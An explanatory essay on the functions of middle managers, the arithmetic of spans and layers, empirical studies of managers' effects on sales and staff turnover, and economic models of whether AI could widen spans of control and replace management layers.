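# What middle managers do, and which of their functions AI can take over

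## What is a middle manager, and why do companies have layers of them?

Middle managers sit between a company's top executives and its front line. They direct other people's work and report to a manager who is not a top executive. In a large firm, the manager of a factory department, the head of a regional sales office and an engineering manager some levels below the chief technology officer would all count. The research review behind the Journal of Management Studies' *Lost in the Middle?* describes them, among other things, as a connection between strategy and daily operations. They pass information up and down the hierarchy and deal with colleagues at their own level.

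Companies made widespread cuts to middle management jobs in the 1980s and 1990s, and there have been periodic predictions that the job would disappear (Heyden and Ambrosini, *Middle Management in Strategic Management*). Companies are now cutting these jobs again. *Jack Dorsey and Roelof Botha think AI can make middle management obsolete* (Munis, 2026) reports that Amazon cut 14,000 corporate jobs late in 2025, partly to "remove organizational layers", and that Meta's AI team has one manager for every 50 employees. The article focuses on Block, a payments company whose chief executive, Jack Dorsey, laid off about 40% of the staff in February 2026 and expects AI to make middle management unnecessary.

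Whether AI can take over middle managers' work depends on what the layers of management are for. People who study organisations have more than one answer, and AI would need different abilities under each.

### The basic terms

An individual contributor is an employee who manages nobody. A manager's span of control, or span, is the number of people who report directly to that manager. A layer is one level of managers between the front line and the chief executive, and delayering means removing one or more layers. Unless staff numbers fall too, delayering widens the remaining managers' spans, because the people who reported to the departed managers now report to someone else.

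"Middle manager" is harder to define. The simplest definition is someone who manages people and reports to a manager below the top executives. In a deep hierarchy, this includes many first-line supervisors (managers whose reports are all individual contributors). Some writers exclude these supervisors. *Digital transformation and middle managers' leadership skills and behavior*, for example, cites a definition that puts middle managers one level above line managers and two below the chief executive. Healthcare studies use the term even more loosely. *Understanding middle managers' influence in implementing patient safety culture* lists studies that applied it to ward managers, nurse managers or clinical directors, and others that never defined it. Heyden and Ambrosini count five ways of defining the middle, only one of which is position on the organisation chart. Different studies of "middle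 managers" may therefore cover people with quite different jobs.

### How the span sets the number of managers

Take a company with 10,000 front-line staff and give every manager the same span, s. Everyone except the chief executive has exactly one boss. If M is the number of managers, chief executive included, then M × s counts everybody who has a boss, and that is the 10,000 staff plus all the managers except the one at the top:

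M × s = 10,000 + M − 1, so M = 9,999 / (s − 1)

A front line of N people needs very nearly N / (s − 1) managers, where s, the span, is the number of people who report to each manager. The pyramids below show three spans, with a little rounding near the top.

| Span | Managers at each level, from the bottom up | Total managers | Layers, counting the chief executive as the top one |
|---|---|---|---|
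| 5 | 2,000, 400, 80, 16, 3, 1 | 2,500 | 6 |
| 10 | 1,000, 100, 10, 1 | 1,111 | 4 |
| 20 | 500, 25, 1 | 526 | 3 |

Small increases in span remove many management jobs, especially when spans are narrow. If each manager has s direct reports, adding one more to every team eliminates one in s management jobs. Increasing the span from 5 to 6 cuts the number of managers from 2,500 to 2,000 without cutting any front-line workers. Going from 10 to 11 removes about 111 managers, and going from 20 to 21 removes only about 26.

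The formula also holds when spans differ, provided s is the average over all managers. Harter's *Span of Control* reports survey data from the polling company Gallup showing that the average US span rose from 10.9 in 2024 to 12.1 in 2025. That increase would reduce the number of managers in the company with 10,000 front-line staff from about 1,010 to about 900. But the median team stayed at five or six people, and a minority of very large teams pulled the average up.

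Most of the jobs in the table are at the bottom of the pyramid. With a span of 10, first-line supervisors make up 1,000 of the 1,111 managers. If the company removed the level of 100 managers above them and changed nothing else, it would cut only 9% of its management jobs, and each of the ten managers at the next level would have 100 supervisors to manage. To run on three layers with equal spans, it would have to raise every span from 10 to about 22, which would reduce the total to fewer than 500 managers. So when a company announces that it is "removing layers", readers can't tell how many jobs are lost unless they also know what happened to spans on the front line.

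Real companies are also less regular than these pyramids. In *Collaborative Work Management Technologies and Managerial Intensity in U.S. Corporations*, Gulati, Marchetti and Puranam (2026) distinguish the span and the number of layers from managerial intensity, the share of managers among all employees. They show two ten-person firms that each have five managers but different numbers of layers. The average span also differs if one averages level by level, as researchers typically do. A company can therefore remove a layer and still have as many managers as before.

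### Three explanations of hierarchy

The arithmetic takes the span as given. It does not explain why a company should not have one manager with 10,000 reports.

One reason companies have layers of managers is that a person can take in only so much information at a time. Radner's *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing* (1993) models managers as information processors with limited capacity, and measures a firm's efficiency by how many processors it uses and how long it takes to act on information it receives. Using more processors can shorten the delay. Suppose the chief executive wants the total of 10,000 sales figures, and a person needs a minute to add in each one. Working alone, the chief executive would need 10,000 minutes, or about 21 eight-hour working days. In the pyramid with a span of 10, each supervisor adds ten figures in ten minutes and passes the total up. Managers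 at each higher level then add ten totals in the same way. The chief executive has the answer after 40 minutes, but the company needs 1,110 more managers.

Another explanation for these layers is that some problems are harder than others. In a knowledge hierarchy, people higher up can solve problems that their subordinates cannot. Gulati and colleagues associate this idea with the economist Luis Garicano, among others. At an insurer, a claims handler settles ordinary claims, a supervisor takes the unusual ones, and the head of department handles only those that neither of them could settle. Few people then need to know the hardest material, and those who do spend no time on easy questions.

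The remaining explanation for layers of managers is that someone needs the authority to decide, even when everyone is well informed. Suppose a sales manager has promised a customer a feature for June and an engineering manager, who may be equally well informed, refuses to release it before August. Gulati and colleagues describe how such a conflict moves up the hierarchy until it reaches the first supervisor the two sides share. Puranam, Alexy and Reitzig (2014), in *What's "New" About New Forms of Organizing?*, observe that in traditional businesses formal authority is often both the source of decisions about how to organise and the means of enforcing them. They also count the authority to allocate tasks among the key features of an employment contract. Foss and Klein (2023), in *Rethinking Hierarchy*, defend hierarchies partly because they give specialists predictability and accountability.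 This means that people know in advance who will decide, and that someone has to answer for the decision afterwards.

A company may have layers for all of these reasons at once, but what AI would have to do to replace managers depends on the reason. If managers mostly process information, a system that reads and summarises faster than they do could make them redundant. If they serve as experts for hard cases, the system would also have to solve those cases or equip front-line staff to solve them. If layers exist to settle who may decide, faster summaries and better answers would not be enough, because somebody still needs the right to choose and must bear the consequences.

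### Five problems that every organisation has to solve

For sorting a manager's actual work, a finer list is more useful. Puranam and colleagues proposed in 2014 that every organisation must solve four problems, which concern tasks, the people who do them, rewards and information. Puranam and Clement (2020), in *The Organizational Analytics E-Book*, add the handling of exceptions, on the ground that no set of solutions is likely to be perfect or permanent. The five look like this for a company that wants to open a warehouse by March:

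- Dividing tasks: what needs doing? Somebody has to break the goal into finding a site, signing a lease, hiring staff and fitting the shelves.
- Allocating tasks: who does what? The person who negotiates the lease is probably not the one who should hire the forklift drivers.
- Providing information: who needs to know what, so that the pieces fit together? The fitters need the date on which the lease begins. A company can arrange for people to talk more, or it can reduce the need for talk with plans, schedules and standards.
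- Distributing rewards: who gets what in return for the effort? Pay is the obvious reward, but titles, promotion and the choice of colleagues count too.
- Handling exceptions: what happens when the landlord pulls out a week before the opening? An exception is a case that the normal routine does not cover and that someone has to decide.

Puranam and colleagues argue that solutions to their original four problems are necessary and sufficient for an organisation to exist. Their argument doesn't require those solutions to come from a manager. Two of their examples, Wikipedia and Linux (an operating system that volunteers and companies develop together), face the same problems as a conventional firm but solve some of them differently. The list is therefore a fair test for AI. For each problem, one can ask who or what would solve it without the manager.

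*Skill Deprioritization*, a study of hiring at 1,820 listed US companies around the release of ChatGPT, sorts the skills in job advertisements by the five problems. It also splits reward distribution into monitoring work and setting incentives, and exception handling into operational faults and conflicts between people. These finer categories are useful because software that notices a late delivery may be no help when two colleagues refuse to work together.

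### The argument for replacing the layers with AI

Dorsey and Botha make the strongest case for doing without the layers in their essay *From Hierarchy to Intelligence*, dated 31 March 2026. Roelof Botha is a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia and a member of Block's board. The essay begins with the Roman army, where eight soldiers shared a tent under one leader, ten such groups made a century, six centuries a cohort and ten cohorts a legion. At every level a commander gathered information from below and relayed decisions from above. Prussia added a class of trained staff officers after its defeat by Napoleon in 1806. Army engineers then took military organisation to the American railroads, where Daniel McCallum drew the first organisation chart in the mid-1850s for a line more than 500 miles long. Dorsey and Botha see the same design in all of these organisations, and their case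 for replacing it rests on six premises.

1. Hierarchy exists to route information. Managers find out what is happening in their teams and relay it up and down the chain.
2. One leader can manage only about three to eight people, so a large organisation needs many layers, and every added layer slows the information down.
3. Companies that tried to escape this trade-off had no other router powerful enough. Spotify moved back towards conventional management as it grew, Zappos lost many employees after it abolished management titles, and Valve's flat structure proved hard to extend beyond a few hundred people.
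4. In a company that works remotely, the work already leaves records that a machine can read, such as messages, documents, code and designs.
5. AI can turn those records into a "world model" of the company, a constantly updated picture of what people are building, what is stuck and where the resources are. Anyone can consult it without going through a manager.
6. Payments data give the system reliable knowledge of customers, because people's spending is more honest than their answers to surveys.

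Under the last premise, the system takes over planning as well as reporting. Dorsey and Botha imagine a restaurant heading into a seasonal dip in income. The system recognises the pattern, puts together a short-term loan with a suitable repayment schedule and offers it before the owner looks for one. If the system cannot assemble such an offer because Block lacks a component, Block learns what to build next without a product manager having to guess. They conclude that a company organised this way needs no permanent layer of middle managers.

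They still leave a good deal to people. Employees work at what the essay calls the edge, where the system meets the world, and supply what it cannot perceive, such as cultural context, trust and the mood of a room. They also make the ethical decisions, deal with novel situations and take charge when a mistake could destroy the company. Three roles remain. Individual contributors build and run the systems. A "directly responsible individual" owns a particular problem, such as the loss of merchants in one market segment, for perhaps 90 days, with authority to draw people from several teams. Player-coaches develop staff while still doing a substantial share of the team's work. In Sequoia's *Jack Dorsey*, a podcast interview with both men, the host suggested that AI would make most of the decisions in such a company. Both rejected the idea, and Dorsey said AI gives people more context for the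 decisions they make.

He said that at most about five people stood between him and any employee at Block, and that he wanted to bring that down to two or three within the year. Ideally, all 6,000 employees would report to him. If every manager had the same span, a company of 6,000 would need a span of eight or nine with three managers between the front line and the chief executive, or about 18 with two. A span of 18 is more than double the limit in the essay's second premise, so reaching the lower target depends on AI taking over much of what now keeps spans narrow.

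The idea has found readers outside the technology business. Lin (2026) discussed it in June in *AI Organizations Without Managers*, on a United Nations University blog. Of the five problems, Dorsey and Botha assign providing information almost entirely to the system. They split dividing and allocating tasks between the system, which finds the gaps in what Block can offer, and the directly responsible individuals, who set priorities and assemble teams. The people at the edge handle exceptions. Their essay doesn't propose how to handle rewards, or what to do when two directly responsible individuals want the same engineers.

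## What do middle managers do all day, and does it change results?

Studies that record how managers spend their days, and others that measure what changes when one manager replaces another, suggest that managers do more than pass information along. Dorsey and Botha's case for removing layers of management begins with the narrower premise that managers exist to relay information.

### How managers spend their time

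The best-known record of how managers spend their days comes from Henry Mintzberg, a management scholar who observed five chief executives for a week each and published his findings in 1973. The executives averaged 36 written and 16 spoken contacts a day, nearly all on different subjects, according to OpenStax's *What Do Managers Do*. They spent a median of nine minutes on any one issue. Thinkers50's *The Nature of Managerial Work*, a summary of Mintzberg's book of that name, adds that they preferred talking to writing, and current, specific problems to routine ones.

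Only part of this evidence on chief executives applies to middle managers. Middle managers are probably interrupted often too, since people lower down had even more interruptions. Knowt's *The Manager's Job*, a set of study notes on one of Mintzberg's articles, says that foremen, who are first-line supervisors, averaged 583 activities per eight-hour shift, or about one every 50 seconds. Middle managers probably also spend most of their day with other people. OpenStax reports that John Kotter, who studied successful general managers over five years, found that they worked alone for only a quarter of their time. But a chief executive's conversations are a poor guide to those of a regional sales manager, who has to meet targets set from above and keep a boss informed.

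A grocery chain in an eastern EU country provides more direct evidence. Friebel, Heinz and Zubanov (2020), in *Middle Managers, Personnel Turnover and Performance*, asked its store managers how they divided their time among four kinds of work:

- Administration, such as supplying accounting data to head office.
- Coordination, which in a grocery store means managing the flow of goods.
- People work, which covers managing, training and talking to employees, and dealing with those who quit.
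- Hands-on work with customers.

The managers estimated that they spent an average of 39% of their time on people work and 61% on the other three categories combined. Some people work involves passing on information, but training a new cashier or replacing one who has left does not, so relaying information was only part of the job at this company. The stores had about 24 employees each, and their managers had tasks, such as keeping shelves full, that an engineering manager doesn't have. A survey with fixed categories also misses any work its designers didn't think of, which is one reason to watch managers instead of asking them.

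Managers can spend a lot of time on tasks that aren't worth doing. In *Identifying and Eliminating Potentially Harmful Forms of Workplace Control*, Friebel, Heinz and colleagues (2024) asked workers and managers at a large German bakery chain about the checklists they had to complete. In a random half of its stores, the chain then dropped two of the checklists that staff considered most time-consuming and least useful. Sales rose in those stores and store managers became much less likely to leave, while the researchers found no measurable increase in workplace problems. Companies can evidently drop some of a manager's administrative work without automating it.

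### Separating the manager from the store

A store may do well because of its manager or because it stands next to a railway station. Researchers can separate these two effects when managers move between stores. Suppose Ana runs a company's North store and Ben runs its South store, and then they swap. The table gives invented figures for monthly sales per worker.

| | Under Ana | Under Ben |
|---|---|---|
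| North store | 110 | 100 |
| South store | 88 | 80 |

Before the swap, Ana's store sold 110 per worker and Ben's sold 80, a gap of 37.5%. The swap shows that either store sells 10% more under Ana than under Ben, and that North sells 25% more than South under either manager. Together, these two effects account for the whole gap, since 1.10 × 1.25 = 1.375.

For large numbers of stores, researchers turn the same idea into an equation. The version in Metcalfe, Sollaci and Syverson (2023), in *Managers and Productivity in Retail*, is:

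log(sales per worker) = store effect + manager effect + month effect + residual

The logarithm lets researchers add effects that would otherwise multiply. The month effect removes swings that hit the whole company, such as Christmas, and the residual is whatever remains. If a store keeps the same manager throughout, researchers cannot separate the manager's effect from the store's, so the method depends on managers who move between stores. Researchers can compare two managers only if a chain of moves links their stores. If no manager moves between a company's East Coast and West Coast stores, they cannot rank the managers on one coast against those on the other.

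The method is misleading if the timing of managers' moves depends on temporary changes in a store's business. If head office sent its best managers to stores just as local business was picking up, the method would credit them with the recovery. Researchers therefore check whether sales were already changing before the new manager arrived. They also check whether managers who move from weak stores to strong ones gain about as much as those moving the other way lose. Researchers estimate each manager's effect from a limited number of months, so they also have to correct for chance, which makes the gap between good and bad managers look wider than it is.

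### What better managers changed

*An Anatomy of Managerial Attention* (Adhvaryu, Howell and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to 220 Colombian stores of a supermarket chain between January 2017 and June 2020. The chain said it rotated managers at random as part of their career development, and the researchers' tests showed no sign that it was sending particular managers to particular stores. An average store had 103 workers, eight managers, 826 suppliers and almost 55,000 products, far more than anyone could monitor. Some of the managers were first-line supervisors, such as the person in charge of a shift at the deli counter, but the results were broadly similar when the lowest grade was left out.

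The researchers called managers good if their effect on sales per worker was above the median. Sales rose by 12.4% at 87 stores with below-median management that received a good manager. Part of this rise results from the method, because the researchers used sales from the same period to decide which managers were good.

The changes in how the stores operated are more informative. Products sold out less often, by 16.7% according to the paper's text but 11.5% according to its table of results. The value of the stock also fell by 7%, so holding more stock doesn't explain the improvement. Good managers changed prices no more often than their predecessors, but the products they repriced sold better afterwards, even when the price had gone up.

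But stores also held far fewer training sessions after a good manager arrived, and absenteeism rose. Adhvaryu and colleagues conclude that good managers were better at choosing what to attend to, rather than doing more of everything. In a later survey of 183 senior store managers, the high performers tended to score lower on tests of cognitive and emotional ability, so general cleverness does not seem to explain their results. Companies already record stock levels and prices, and software could help with many of the choices these managers make. The researchers leave open whether such technology would replace good managers or free them for more valuable work.

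Metcalfe and colleagues found even larger differences at two retailers, one American and one British, with thousands of stores between them. Head office set most prices and management practices, so the differences came largely from how each manager ran a store within the same rules. Managers accounted for 25% to 35% of the variation in sales per worker. Going from a manager at the 10th percentile to one at the 90th raised productivity by 22% to 82%, depending on the group of linked stores. The American figures come from small groups, each with fewer than 20 managers. Managers who had done well in ordinary months also did better than average during the Covid-19 pandemic, when much of the normal routine no longer applied.

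Neither company seems to have known who its good managers were. Managers' pay and length of service did not predict their effect on productivity, and replacements were on average no better than the people they replaced. A company that cannot identify its best managers may well lose them when it cuts layers of management.

The measured effect of managers may also be larger in retail than elsewhere. Metcalfe and colleagues cite research in which managers explained about 9% of the variation in productivity at Italian social security offices and about 7% of production differences at car plants. Another study they cite found that hospital managers had no detectable effect on health-related measures of productivity. Store managers may have more room to affect results, and sales figures capture many of the ways they do so. The figures do not show what the good managers did differently. Lazear, Shaw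 and Stanton's research on first-line supervisors suggests that good managers teach their workers, and Minni's suggests that they move people into jobs that suit them.

Ethan Mollick of the University of Pennsylvania studied commercial PC games from 1994 to 2006, comparing the influence of middle managers with that of designers, who are meant to have the ideas. Each game comes with a long list of credits, as CBS News' *Study* explains, so he could see who had worked on it and follow people from one game to the next. *Who has a greater impact on a game's financial performance* (OToole, 2012) reports that producers, the industry's middle managers, had more influence on a game's revenue than its designers did. Mollick attributes this to the producers' role in managing projects, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Why Middle Managers May Be the Most Important People in Your Company*.

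Mollick's data came from the industry's ordinary hiring, so producers with several hits may get bigger budgets and better designers. A producer takes charge of a project and sees it through to release, much like the "directly responsible individuals" whom Dorsey and Botha want to keep. His result is good evidence that managing a project well is valuable, but a company could accept that and still do without a permanent layer of managers.

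### People work and staff turnover

Many offices have no sales per worker to compare. *People Management Skills, Employee Attrition, and Manager Rewards* (Hoffman and Tadelis, 2018) used employees' opinions of their managers instead. Once a year, a large technology company asked its staff six questions about their immediate manager, including whether the manager set clear expectations, coached them and deserved their trust. About 95% replied. Each manager's score was the share of employees who agreed, averaged over the six questions.

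Going from a manager at the 10th percentile to one at the 90th predicted 60% lower staff turnover. Higher-rated managers also kept more of the people the company least wanted to lose. Unhappy teams might rate their managers poorly for reasons unrelated to the manager, so Hoffman and Tadelis looked separately at employees who joined after others had rated the manager, and at managers who moved to another location or function. The link between ratings and turnover held in both cases.

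Most other results did not improve consistently. Employees of highly rated managers did not get faster pay rises, more promotions or more patents, and the evidence on their performance ratings was mixed. Hoffman and Tadelis suggest that employees may have stayed because they enjoyed their jobs more, without becoming more productive. They also could not observe most of what these employees produced, so some gains may have gone unmeasured.

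Friebel and colleagues ran an experiment at the grocery chain, which provides stronger evidence of cause and effect. The chain's cashiers were quitting at a rate of 70% to 90% a year. In September 2015 the chief executive and the head of human resources wrote to the managers of 60 randomly chosen stores out of 238. They asked the managers to do what they could to reduce turnover, and in particular to talk to their employees. Managers of another 59 stores got the same request along with material about careers at the company.

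The monthly quit rate fell to about two percentage points below the roughly 7% in stores that had received nothing, a reduction of a fifth to a quarter. The effect lasted nine months and then faded, though a reminder a year after the first letter revived it briefly. There was no effect in stores that changed managers during those months, which suggests that it depended on what individual managers were doing. The researchers think the managers' efforts did not last because the company had attached no bonus to the new goal.

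Sales did not change. Managers who received the plain letter spent about 20 to 26 minutes more a day managing people and about 19 minutes less with customers, without working longer hours. Both estimates are imprecise, but they would explain why sales stayed the same, because the stores would have gained from keeping experienced cashiers and lost from having the manager on the shop floor less. The company still saved money overall, because each resignation cost it around 250 euros in administration and training. Software that took over a manager's paperwork could in principle free those 20 minutes without reducing the time spent with customers.

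In another 60 stores, managers only passed on the information about careers. Quits fell by less there, and the fall was not statistically significant. The differences between the groups were too uncertain in any one quarter to prove that employees responded to attention rather than information.

How employees interpret a manager's attention may also matter. *Managerial Attention, Employee Attrition, and Productivity* (Wu and Liu, 2021) reports on a six-month experiment at 157 stores of a spa chain in China, where each manager directly supervised 10 to 20 people. In two-thirds of the stores, managers received a weekly list of employees they had to talk to privately. Half of these managers got randomly chosen names, and the other half got the names of employees whose survey answers showed negative emotions.

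Conversations with randomly chosen employees reduced attrition by 13.9% and raised revenue by 6.6%, but conversations with unhappy employees had no significant effect on either. Wu and Liu argue that employees think a manager who talks to everybody cares about them, while one who appears only when somebody is miserable cares about the numbers. If they are right, using AI to flag employees who are about to resign and then sending a manager to talk to them may not work. However, the grocery managers seem to have concentrated on the people most likely to leave, and their quit rates did fall. The results may differ because the grocery managers relied on their own knowledge of their staff rather than a list.

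### A good manager, a bad manager and no manager

These researchers compared managers with other managers, or with themselves when they behaved differently, but did not observe what happens without a manager. The rotation method can't estimate this, because adding the same amount to every manager effect and subtracting it from every store effect leaves the predicted sales unchanged. Researchers therefore have to choose a baseline for each group of linked stores and measure every manager against it. They can establish that Ana sells 10% more than Ben, but not whether a store sells more with Ben than with no manager.

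In the invented example, the South store sells 80 per worker under Ben. With nobody in charge, it might sell 50 because no one orders the stock, or 85 because Ben was getting in the way. The figures in the table are consistent with either outcome. A wide gap between good and bad managers can be an argument for cutting management jobs, if the worst managers do harm and the company knows who they are, but it is equally an argument for giving weak managers better tools. In Colombia, Adhvaryu and colleagues found that the arrival of a manager, without regard to quality, had no significant effect on sales. But those stores already had eight managers on average, so the finding doesn't show how a store would do with none. Evidence on that has to come from companies that have removed managers.

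A large effect at one level of management also does not justify the levels above it. Store managers can see the shelves and talk to the cashiers, but a regional manager at the grocery chain oversaw about ten stores. The company decided against asking regional managers to tackle staff turnover because they were too little involved with the people in each store. At the German bakery chain, however, regional managers knew something about individual stores that would have helped head office decide where to drop the checklists. Before the chain dropped them, Friebel and colleagues had the regional managers predict which of their stores would benefit, and the improvements occurred entirely in those stores. A company without regional managers would have to get the same judgement from somebody else.

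## How many people can one manager supervise, and does AI change the number?

A regional manager at the grocery chain oversaw about ten stores. Whether the same person could have overseen twenty depends on how often the store managers needed help and how long helping them took. AI could change both. It can answer some of the questions people now take to their manager, but someone may then have to check its answers.

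### How many questions a manager has time for

Economists can work out a span from these two quantities using Luis Garicano's 2000 model of a knowledge hierarchy, in which workers solve the problems they can and pass the rest up to a manager. *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization* (Bloom, Garicano and colleagues, 2013) uses a version of the model to explain why companies don't train everybody to solve everything. Training is expensive, and workers would seldom use what they learned about rare problems. Leaving those problems to a manager saves on training, but the company then has to pay someone to answer questions instead of producing anything.

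Take an insurer where each claims handler receives one claim an hour. Let u be the share of claims that handlers pass up, and h the time, in hours, that the manager spends on each of those. Every handler then uses h × u of each hour the manager works, so the largest possible team is:

span = 1 / (h × u)

If handlers pass up a quarter of their claims (u = 0.25) and each of those claims takes the manager half an hour (h = 0.5), each handler takes up 7.5 minutes of the manager's time per hour, so the manager can supervise eight handlers. In practice the number would be a little lower, because the claims don't arrive at regular intervals and a manager with no spare time would keep handlers waiting.

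Suppose AI helps the handlers settle half of the claims they used to pass up to the manager. That halves u and doubles the span to 16. But the company may want the manager to check every claim that AI helped to settle. If checking a claim takes as long as answering one, each handler takes up as much of the manager's time as before, and the span is back to eight. In effect h has doubled, because the manager now does an hour of work for every claim that handlers still pass up.

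| | Manager's time per handler, each hour | Span |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 7.5 minutes | 8 |
| AI halves the claims passed up, and nobody checks its work | 3.75 minutes | 16 |
| The same, but checking takes as long as answering | 7.5 minutes | 8 |
| The same, but checking takes 10 minutes and AI is wrong in a fifth of cases | 5.75 minutes | about 10 |

In the last row, the manager spends ten minutes checking each AI-assisted claim and another half hour on the one in five that turns out to be wrong. That averages 16 minutes per claim, compared with 30 for answering the question directly. In *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy*, Xu, Hou and colleagues (2025) derive the same condition more formally, showing that when AI helps workers with problems beyond their own knowledge, the company gains only if checking and correcting take less of the expert's time than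 answering would have.

### Why some tools push decisions down and others push them up

Bloom and colleagues distinguish between tools that make it easier to look up information and tools that make it easier to talk to someone else. In one of their examples, a nurse with good information at hand can now diagnose many complaints that used to need a doctor. In another, an ambassador in a distant country a century ago could decide matters of war and peace because it was so difficult to ask the government at home. Once asking became easy, the important decisions moved back to the capital.

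Both effects fit Garicano's formula. Better information lets workers solve more problems themselves, which lowers u and widens the span. Easier communication lowers h, but it also gives the company less reason to train its workers, so they ask more often and u rises. Suppose the insurer's manager can now handle a question in 0.4 hours instead of 0.5. If the company responds by hiring less experienced handlers who refer 30% of their claims to the manager, the span rises from 8 to 8.3. If they refer a third, it falls to 7.5.

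To test this, Bloom and colleagues combined data on software at American and European manufacturers with a survey of how much their plant managers and workers could decide for themselves. Workers had more autonomy where the plant used software for designing and making parts. Plant managers had more say over investment, hiring and new products where the company used enterprise resource planning (ERP), which brings data on orders, stock, production and finance into one system. Plant managers also had wider spans where these information tools were in use. Where companies had intranets, workers and plant managers both decided less, but intranets had no clear effect on spans.

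Companies that delegate more may also be more likely to buy ERP, which would produce the same pattern even if the software had no effect. The researchers therefore used each firm's distance from Walldorf, the German town where the leading ERP vendor started, to predict ERP adoption. Firms nearby were more likely to have adopted the software, and distance is unlikely to affect delegation in any other way. For intranets, they used differences in telecommunications costs caused by national regulation. The results became stronger when they used these measures.

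The study predates today's AI, which can work as either sort of tool. An assistant that helps a claims handler with an unusual policy resembles the design software. A system that gives head office live information about every branch is closer to the intranet. Dorsey and Botha's "world model" would be both, since anyone at Block could consult it. They expect it to let people at the edge of the company decide more, but it would also make it easier for the chief executive to decide things for them.

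### The part of the job that AI may not shrink

If AI could reduce all the time a manager spends on each employee, better AI could in principle keep widening the span forever. In *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital* (2026), Farach, who works at Microsoft, examines what happens if some of that time cannot be reduced. Farach divides it into routine coordination, which AI can shrink, and consequential decisions, which still need a person because the work could go in very different directions and trying out the alternatives beforehand would be too expensive. In a newsroom, for example, AI can draft routine briefs, but an editor has to decide whether to run a contested story.

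In simplified notation, if R is the share of a manager's time that each employee takes for routine matters and J is the share for judgement, then:

span = 1 / (J + R / (1 + A))

Here A measures how much AI helps with the routine part, starting from zero. As A grows, the routine part shrinks towards zero and the span approaches 1/J. The table gives an example with invented figures for a manager who works 40 hours a week. When A is zero, each employee requires four hours of routine coordination (R = 0.10) and one hour of judgement (J = 0.025) from the manager each week.

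| Routine time per employee | Judgement time per employee | Span |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 1 hour | 8 |
| 2 hours | 1 hour | 13 |
| 1 hour | 1 hour | 20 |
| 24 minutes | 1 hour | 29 |
| None | 1 hour | 40 |

This manager can never supervise more than 40 people, however good the AI becomes. A span of 40 would still eliminate most management jobs. Counting every layer of management, a company with 10,000 front-line staff would need about 256 managers instead of 1,428. Farach's own example uses lower numbers, with a span that starts at about 3.3 and cannot exceed 16.7.

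The limit is very sensitive to J, the hours of judgement each employee needs from the manager per week. Dorsey's ideal of having all 6,000 employees report to him would leave 24 seconds a week for each, so it would work only if almost nobody needed a decision from him. J may also differ between managers. Someone who needs half an hour per employee could eventually lead 80 people, and someone who needs two hours only 20. In Farach's model, such differences determine which managers end up with the largest teams and the highest pay. How quickly a manager learns to benefit from AI matters only until teams reach their final size.

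Nobody has measured the value of J, which Farach acknowledges assuming. If J is zero, the limit disappears. J may also shrink as experiments get cheaper. A company that can show two versions of a web page to different customers doesn't need a manager to guess which is better, but it can't build a factory in two places to see which does better.

Farach cites a benchmark that asks AI models to choose between alternatives in software and research projects. The models were right 62.3% of the time when the deciding evidence was already available, but only 21.0% when it would emerge after substantial further work. The results are a reason to take the limit seriously, but they don't show that it is permanent, since the models improved with training. They also don't show that human managers would do better, because the benchmark has no figures for how well people would have chosen in advance.

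### Why spans might narrow before they widen

The insurer in the example kept the same handlers after it introduced AI, but a real company might hire different people. Xu and colleagues allow for this in a model of workers and experts, where the experts represent middle managers who handle exceptions and check quality. They conclude that as AI improves, spans first narrow and only later widen. Why spans narrow depends on what the company uses AI for.

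| What AI does | Knowledge the company wants from workers | Why spans narrow at first | Why they widen later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carries out workers' easier tasks | More | There are fewer workers, but experts get about as many hard cases | Better-trained workers pass up fewer cases |
| Helps workers with harder problems | Less | Less knowledgeable workers need experts more often | AI handles enough of the extra problems |
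| Answers workers' questions in place of an expert | Less | Workers ask more, and experts check the work that AI guided | AI takes over more of the experts' consultations |
| Helps experts answer faster | Less | Workers ask more | The time saved outweighs the extra questions |

When AI does the easier tasks, the company needs fewer workers, but those who remain must understand the work well enough to check AI's output. Because there are fewer of them, paying for more knowledge costs less in total. Eventually these workers solve so many problems themselves that the company can cut experts faster than workers. Before then, the drop in workers per expert can be very small. With one set of values that Xu and colleagues use for their charts, and AI that gets a quarter of its tasks wrong, their formula gives about 3.4 workers per expert without AI, about 3.3 when AI does 40% of the tasks, and 6.8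 when it does 80%.

The span can drop much more when AI answers workers' questions, which is the use closest to replacing a manager. With another set of the paper's values and an error rate of 20%, workers solve 65% of problems by themselves before the company adopts AI. Afterwards the company can save on wages by hiring people who solve only 37%, because AI helps with much of the rest. But experts have to review all the work that AI guided, so the company needs more of them than before, even though it saves money. At the point where adoption first pays off, the span falls from 3.6 to 2.2, and even AI that could answer nearly every question would bring it back only to about 3.5.

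These figures illustrate the mechanism and are not forecasts, and they assume that people check everything AI does. If the same company checked only a sample, it would need fewer experts but would let some errors through. Xu and colleagues cite research showing that after 2022, early-career employment fell by about 13% in the occupations most exposed to AI, while senior employment in them held steady or grew. This is consistent with narrowing spans, but senior employees often manage nobody, so it isn't direct evidence about managers. Xu and colleagues advise companies not to flatten the hierarchy in advance, because experts may become a bottleneck just as AI produces more work for them to check.

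*The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay, 2026) has a result that looks more favourable to flattening. In its model, a company assigns each task to whichever person or AI system costs less once the risk of errors is included, and AI can lead to fewer layers and wider spans. But the model comes close to assuming this result, because it takes as given that a company can remove a layer without raising its costs whenever its hierarchy is deeper than the one that suits an all-human company. It also mostly leaves out the handling of exceptional problems that employees refer upwards, which is the work that limits the span in Garicano's model. The paper describes its results as conditional statements rather than forecasts.

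### What happens when supervisors have more people

In all of these models, managers are there to deal with problems that reach them. A study of airlines found that supervisors with small teams were useful for another reason. Airports with more supervisors per worker turned aircraft round faster, had more productive staff and gave better service. Gittell recalls in *Engaging Co-workers in Relational Leadership* having expected the opposite, that airlines whose front-line staff worked well together would need fewer supervisors.

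American Airlines had spent the previous decade cutting supervisors to become leaner and give employees more power. Each remaining supervisor oversaw an average of 33.8 airport workers, compared with 8.7 at Southwest Airlines. These were all first-line supervisors, not middle managers. At American, they had little time to do more than announce targets and measure results. When a flight left late, they looked for the group to blame because headquarters required a report. One told Gittell that they only had time for "the bad apples".

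Southwest's supervisors loaded bags and filled in at the gates when the team was short. They also spent more time coaching, and when there was a delay, they asked the staff how to prevent the next one. Gittell's 2001 statistical study, *Supervisory Span, Relational Coordination and Flight Departure Performance*, attributes the better results to better coordination among the workers. Teams whose supervisors had fewer people to manage had stronger shared goals, knew more about one another's jobs and had more respect for one another.

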